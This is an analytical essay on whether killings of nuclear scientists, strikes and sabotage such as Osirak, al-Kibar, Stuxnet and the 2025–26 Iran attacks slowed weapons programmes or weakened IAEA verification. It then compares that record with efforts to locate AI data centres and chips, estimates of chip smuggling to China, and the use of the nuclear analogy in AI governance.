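Outside an armed conflict, a state that sends agents to kill a foreign scientist violates the other state's sovereignty and the victim's right to life. The usual defence is that a nuclear attack would be so destructive that a threatened country cannot wait for one. That defence requires good evidence that a weapon is coming. In 2025, Netanyahu said he had "precise intelligence" that Iran was starting to turn its enriched uranium into weapons, but Salem and Shalev report that American assessments had found no evidence that Iran was trying to do so.

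The law is more permissive during a war, when soldiers are lawful targets. Some of the Iranian scientists belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, and Israel could defend killing them on that ground. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. According to 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, designing or making weapons does not normally count as taking a direct part. Some of the experts the committee consulted doubted whether this should hold for someone whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons scientist in the Second World War. Such an exception might cover Fakhrizadeh, but it is hard to see how it could cover a junior researcher whom Israel killed because he might one day replace someone.

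Supporters also argue that killing a few specialists is better than fighting a war over their work. That argument was stronger in 2012, because the killings in 2025 and 2026 were part of wars. Other people also died in the attacks, and the strike that killed Fouladvand killed nine people in all. A scientist is less innocent than a bystander because he can choose to stop weapons work, but he may not be free to leave, and his family and neighbours did not choose that work.

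Killing scientists can also undermine grant programmes and inspections, which both ask scientists to identify themselves and describe what they know. The Security Council named Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi in a sanctions resolution in 2007, and Israel later killed Abbasi and is widely thought to have killed Fakhrizadeh. Israel plainly had its own sources, so there is no reason to think it needed the resolution to find them. But a government whose scientists have been killed will be less willing to let inspectors meet the others, and a scientist has less reason to admit to weapons experience if doing so could help someone kill him.

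## Attacks and sabotage, before and after

Israel and the United States have also attacked the buildings and machines that weapons scientists need. A fair test of these attacks would compare what the target country did with what it would have done if nobody had attacked, which can only be guessed. Supporters and critics both instead compare the nuclear programme before and after.

### Osirak, 1981

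On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards on the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

A simple before-and-after comparison favours Israel, because Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the attack. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons programme in June 1981. Some of its leaders and scientists wanted one, but the work lacked direction. The reactor was also badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. Its highly enriched fuel would have produced very little, so Iraq would have had to place natural uranium around the core without French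 technicians or inspectors noticing. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed until 1991.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the effort grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. His budget figure is ten times the one Hymans gives, and before the 2003 invasion he wrongly warned that Iraq was within a few years of a bomb. His numbers therefore deserve little weight, though the effort certainly did grow.

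The opposing view is that Saddam already wanted the bomb and the attack only made him look for another way to get it. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that he had seen nuclear weapons since the 1970s as cover for a conventional war against Israel. Enriching uranium was also a harder route than buying a reactor. Braut-Hegghammer accepts this point and calls the attack's effects mixed.

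No one can know what Iraq would have done with a working, inspected reactor. The nearest evidence is Iraq's other inspected fuel, which it left alone until its crash programme of 1990. This suggests that inspections would have kept Iraq from misusing Osirak for most of the decade, but a working reactor would probably also have given Iraq more fuel to seize at the end of it. The claim that Israel's attack delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years assumes that Iraq would have misused the reactor early, and the Iraqi sources don't support that.

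### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel destroyed Syria's nearly operational reactor at al-Kibar on 6 September 2007. Syria is not known to have tried to build another, which is the best result that any attacker can claim. This is partly because North Korea had helped to build the reactor and Syria had few nuclear scientists of its own, so it could not easily switch to a home-made programme as Iraq had. Israel also kept silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate.

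American officials had considered a diplomatic alternative that was never tried, which was to expose the reactor and demand that Syria let inspectors in. Syria might have agreed, or stalled until the reactor was running. Defenders of the raid add that Islamic State fighters later overran the region, although the war there could have gone differently if the reactor had survived.

The raid made the inspectors' job harder. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about the site beforehand, and Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. It took them until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The IAEA's board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Nobody has publicly accounted for the uranium fuel the reactor would have needed.

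### Stuxnet and later sabotage

Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges. It raised the frequency of their motors from 1,064 to 1,410 cycles a second and later dropped it almost to zero, while feeding the control system normal readings. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it broke about 1,000 of roughly 8,700 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

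IAEA reports from those years allow a rough comparison. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, but output rose because Iran got more from each machine it ran. Iran made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in the eleven months to October 2009, or a little over 80 kilograms a month, and about 1,420 kilograms in the following twelve months, or 118 a month.

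American officials told reporters that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The nuclear analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. Because output rose, Stuxnet cannot have caused a large absolute setback. But output might have grown faster without it, since Iran had thousands of installed machines standing idle. Iran's centrifuges also broke down often on their own, so some of the 1,000 might have failed anyway. A delay of several months is plausible, but the production figures give little support for two years.

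Later sabotage had clearer political effects. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, and another attack cut the plant's power on 11 April 2021. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent. It was bargaining with the United States at the time and may have wanted the leverage anyway. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed an IAEA camera. Iran removed the remaining cameras and refused to let inspectors replace them for about six months.

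### The wider record

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann surveyed attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They distinguished the direct effect of wrecking equipment from indirect effects, such as scaring off foreign suppliers or hardening the resolve of the target's leaders. Most of the attacks took place during wars, including Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr. The attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar were unusual because the attacker was not otherwise fighting the target. Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that some attacks had delayed nuclear programmes, but they doubted that bombing would stop Iran.

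The list of past attacks is a weak basis for predicting the next one. A few countries account for most of the cases. Governments also tend to attack when they think they can destroy the target, so the list probably makes bombing look more effective than it is.

The 1991 Gulf War showed a more basic limit, which is that an attacker can bomb only the places it knows about. When the air campaign began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in Iraq's programme. The bombing missed much of the equipment, and inspectors destroyed it over the following years.

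### Iran in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over its failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The finding predates the attacks, so they cannot have caused it. The Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026 and treats it as a response to Iran's refusal of access after the bombing, but the board's resolution of 10 June 2026 only recalls the finding of the year before.

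On the same day, Iran told the IAEA that it was setting up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the visit never took place. The United States joined on 22 June, using its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz and cruise missiles on Isfahan. The attacks ended on 24 June.

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the strikes hit seven facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Iran's three working enrichment plants had contained more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 linked groups, called cascades. Based on commercial satellite images, the IAEA judged that the strikes had destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant, extensively damaged the underground halls, and probably done very significant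 damage at Fordow.

Officials gave very different estimates of the damage within a fortnight:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June | The enrichment plants were "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | 24 June | A delay of a few months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Late June | Iran could enrich again within months |
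| US Department of Defense | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Grossi described how soon Iran could run a few cascades, while the Pentagon estimated the delay to the whole programme. Trump and the Israeli government also had a stake in the answer because they were judging their own operation. By September the Institute for Science and International Security had concluded from IAEA data that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

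### Inspectors leave, and a second war

The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo on 9 September and agreed on procedures for inspectors to return, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that by November they had returned only to sites the strikes had missed. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

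Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of an entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the sites had been illegally attacked. Reuters reported on 27 February, in an article carried by Newsmax, that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the 60 per cent uranium was intact. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before, with Grossi advising on verification.

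On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The war had killed more than 7,000 people by June, mostly in Iran and Lebanon, according to Reuters' *US and Iran presidents sign ceasefire agreement* (2026). It did less known damage to nuclear sites than the 2025 strikes. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) notes that the IAEA's assessment had barely changed after three months of a war whose stated aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb.

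A ceasefire in April led to a 14-point memorandum, which Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. It gave negotiators 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Within days the two sides were arguing about what this meant. Vice-President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered that inspectors would get access to the damaged sites only with a final agreement and after practical steps to lift all sanctions, KBC reported. On 8 July, three weeks after the signing, Trump announced that the memorandum was over, according to a later IAEA report as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

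### Back to the Security Council

The IAEA board put off reporting Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council in June 2025 and at several later meetings, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. Murphy (2026) writes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that this was the first such report on Iran in 20 years. He thinks the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure.

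Fighting had resumed by the time of the vote. American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Inspectors could hardly work under air strikes, but Iran had kept them out during the quieter months too.

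Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to grant his agency immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He reported to his board again on 13 November. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Arab News, and Grossi suggested gradual steps towards a return. The agency's inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any material. The IAEA also said it did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

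Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by then inspectors were visiting only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Grossi had said on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted a condemnation of these particular attacks.

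### The case that the strikes worked

Iran was producing highly enriched uranium quickly in the spring of 2025. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by 32.3 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June, according to IAEA figures. That increase contained about 19 kilograms of uranium-235, more than three-quarters of what the IAEA counts as enough for a weapon. There is no public evidence that Iran has enriched any uranium since.

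To make a bomb, Iran would also have to enrich its uranium further and turn it into metal. The strikes damaged both its enrichment plants and the site at Isfahan where it made uranium metal. In October 2026, Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That was sixteen months after the first strikes, longer than the delay suggested in the leaked American assessment.

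Supporters of the strikes can add that monitoring was already failing. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA says it can never restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, so some might have gone to a secret plant before the strikes. On this view, the inspection system lost because of the strikes had worked well at declared plants but poorly in the rest of the country.

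The argument is strong on production but weaker on the bomb, because building one would not require Iran to replace what it lost. A single cascade of about 170 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges could turn part of the 60 per cent stock into one weapon's worth of 90 per cent uranium in about a month, based on the standard formula for enrichment effort and a common estimate of the centrifuges' performance. Iran had 125 cascades before the strikes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names a tunnel complex near Natanz called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild. Satellites could show digging there but not centrifuges inside the tunnels.

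### The case that they made verification worse

Before the attacks, inspectors knew almost exactly how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared. The IAEA says it last verified the whole stock on 17 May 2025, but inspectors kept measuring new material until 12 June. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kilograms from operating records, and they contained less than a fifth of the uranium-235 in one significant quantity. Inspectors are now uncertain about the whole stock, which is enough for about ten weapons.

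Inspectors were also visiting often enough to give some warning. They were at Fordow on 10 June and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. American officials had put Iran's breakout time at about two weeks or less, and with visits that frequent, an attempt to enrich the stock to weapons grade at those plants would have been hard to hide. Detecting one would have given governments a much better reason to bomb. Governments have now lost that warning, and the IAEA relies on satellite images and tips. In September it said it believed more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium remained at one site, which leaves as much as 240 kilograms elsewhere or destroyed.

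Iran also has stronger reasons than before to keep inspectors out. Inspectors who measured the surviving uranium would have to report where it was, and enemies have twice bombed sites Iran had declared. On 3 November, Iran complained to the IAEA that Trump was still publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but a government with nothing to hide would also face it.

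The untried alternative to attacking Iran was a new agreement. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked, and they had met two days before the war of 2026 began. As far as outsiders could tell, neither set of talks was close to success. The 2015 agreement had kept Iran's uranium stock small while both sides observed it, but by 2025 Iran had far more uranium and better centrifuges to bargain with, and less reason to trust an American promise.

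The strikes delayed Iran's enrichment, but the outside world lost reliable knowledge of the material that matters most. That was a good trade if Iran was about to build a bomb, though American assessments had found no evidence that it was. If Iran was keeping the option open and the bombing persuaded its leaders to build one, it was a bad trade. So far they have not visibly done so, which counts against the most alarming predictions, but without inspections it is hard to be sure.

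The damage to the records may outlast the war. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that when the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later. Even if Iran cooperates, it might be unable to recover uranium from collapsed halls and tunnels. About 42 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for one weapon. If inspectors return and find that much missing, they may have to dig through the rubble to learn whether Iran lost it or hid it.

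## Measurements of how well AI chips and data centres can be found

A government that wanted to control AI the way it controls nuclear material would first have to know where the chips are. Private researchers use satellite images and public records to find many of the largest data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, but they have much more trouble finding small ones. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of them there.

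### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates for 96 data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most leads come from company announcements, news reports and existing databases. Some leads name only a county. After reports of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the area for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

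An AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site uses, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. It then works out the power available to the computers, called IT power:

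IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives these towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW, less than 1 per cent above the model's figure.

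OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, illustrates the whole calculation. Images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each building can draw, some from its models and others from direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by 1.4, its usual ratio of total power to IT power for such sites, gives 105 MW for the computers. Eight buildings of that size would need 840 MW, close to the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists for the site.

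The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the power used by the rest of each server and the network. If the chips are Nvidia GB200s, rated at about 1,200 watts each, 824 MW would run about 395,000 of them. Each performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the site would have the equivalent of roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI's figure is 1,019,000.

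Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that gives a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW, though the error is probably smaller because six sources roughly agree. The chip count is less certain because Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. Estimates with errors this large would be useless for plutonium accounting, but they can distinguish a site with 100,000 chips from one with 10,000.

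The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI once wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooler for another. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Images are most useful for checking what companies claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had permission for 15, according to the study. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents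 complained.

The study finds that images are poorly suited to discovering unknown data centres, or to tracking activity at a site once it is running, because little changes outside. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not an independent test of the method.

### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how rules on AI hardware might fail as the number of chips needed to break them gets smaller. They report that Epoch AI had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. (The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes about a million of those as 5 per cent of the total.)

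The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It matches the one in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when the project covered only 13 sites, all in the United States. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. The earlier figure was therefore probably low more because the search had been short than because the sites were hard to see.

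Owners are easier to trace than locations. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is uncertain because errors in the underlying data can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had inflated the unattributed group by about a million H100-equivalents by counting some of Oracle's chips twice.

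### The smallest site a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Smaller sites need less distinctive cooling equipment and have more ordinary buildings to blend in with.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | How common such sites are |
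|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are larger |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | No direct estimate, but fewer than 30,000 data centres are larger |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are larger, and millions of US businesses have similar electrical loads |

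The 10 MW threshold rests on one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

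Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also easier than searching a country for one. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false leads, and someone would have to check each one using permits, company records or a site visit.

Deliberate concealment would lower all these detection figures, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

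Looking for the smallest sites would also bring monitoring closer to mass surveillance. An electricity company has few customers that draw 10 megawatts day and night, and an investigator could look into each one. At 100 kilowatts, the same search would cover the electricity records of millions of businesses, most of which use the power for things like refrigeration. The search would still cover businesses and not households, but hardly any of those businesses would have done anything to attract suspicion.

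### Data centres compared with nuclear sites

A 10 MW data centre in a building of 2,000 square metres uses about 5,000 watts per square metre. That is half as much as an old gaseous diffusion plant and about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant, according to figures from Wood and colleagues. The centrifuge plant described by the National Academies, which could enrich enough uranium for ten weapons a year, would draw about as much power as 300 H100 chips, far below the 10 MW threshold.

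A large data centre is therefore much easier to see than a small centrifuge plant, but someone who needed only a few hundred chips would be about as hard to find as someone running centrifuges.

But finding a data centre is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than finding a secret enrichment plant. An NPT member that hides an enrichment plant has normally broken its safeguards agreement, whatever the plant is used for. Data centres are legal and numerous, and an image of one doesn't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. It often doesn't show whose work the chips are doing either, because AI companies rent capacity under private contracts.

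Nuclear inspectors can also use dust to learn what happened in a building years earlier, but cooling fans don't reveal a data centre's past activity. To check what chips are computing, inspectors would need access to the building, the hardware or the operator's records. Koopmanschap and Barten propose combining inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, security features on the chips, and reruns of declared computations. Like IAEA safeguards, most of these measures would require the consent of the state concerned.

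The number of large data centres would not by itself make inspection impossible. The 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW was probably too low even then, but it is in the same range as the roughly 1,400 nuclear locations that the IAEA covers with about 300 inspectors. Lowering the threshold to 100 kW would raise the number of data centres to between 7 and 21 times the number of nuclear locations.

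### Counting chips from the factory

Monitors could avoid much of the searching by tracking each chip from the factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that AI chips require. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with these chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today and that this will probably remain true for some years.

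A register of new chips would also cover most of the world's AI computing capacity fairly soon. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate continued, chips sold after the register opened would make up 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold after one year and 84 per cent after two. However, the older, unregistered chips would remain a problem if dangerous models came to need fewer chips.

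### Estimates of smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling is the best available test of how well anyone can track chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

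Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI adjusts this number for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each is likely to sell, and gives 700,000.

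The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a share between 10 and 80 per cent. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the documented allegations.

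Other researchers have reached broadly similar totals, but not independently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method for its grey-market calculation. Part of the evidence in CNAS (2025) was a set of 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

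Megaspeed's case resembles a nuclear material balance that does not add up. According to press accounts that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37 per cent of the imports. As with missing plutonium, the gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November.

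According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is large and fits the routes that prosecutors describe, though two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

### Prosecutions

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. In the indictment, prosecutors accused him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's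 *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

On 1 October the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) says he is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say he sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, to which such exports did not require a licence at the time. One order, for 27 servers containing H100s, cost about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 216 chips, far too few for a satellite to reveal at their destination. The indictment relies on bank records and e-mails.

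Both schemes allegedly began in 2023, and charges followed about two and a half to three years later. That is close to the median delay in discovering secret nuclear construction projects, although investigators may have known about the smuggling well before they charged anyone. The delay may matter more for chips because they can do much of their useful work in three years, whereas outsiders usually found the nuclear plants before those plants had produced any weapons material.

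### Location checks in late 2026

In early December 2026, American law did not require exporters to verify where their chips were. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would change that. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site or an electronic location check.

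A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what.

Rehman objects that the audits only have to be periodic, and argues that they should be random so that buyers cannot prepare for them. IAEA inspectors also announce most of their visits, but they leave seals and cameras behind, and the quoted text doesn't require auditors to do the same.

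The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Foster's account is more believable now that Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

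The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's version already included it in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip restrictions that committee members wanted in the final bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering location trackers that day (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

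The Commerce Department has meanwhile tightened licensing with a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Many shipments on the route that Lui allegedly used would now need a licence. But a licence records only where the buyer says the chips will be, so without location checks or visits, officials will still struggle to learn whether the chips stay there.

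## Arguments for and against applying the nuclear record to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Some draw on events of the 1940s. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so an AI developer should not count on secrecy to protect a long lead. Others adapt Cold War deterrence or treat the NPT and the IAEA as models for international agreements. A newer group borrows rules from civil nuclear power, such as requiring operators to prove that their plants are safe and to insure against accidents.

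Critics of applying the nuclear record to AI commonly object that AI is general-purpose and mostly software. They also point out that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes drastic proposals easier to discuss. Her examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it would have locked in America's lead.

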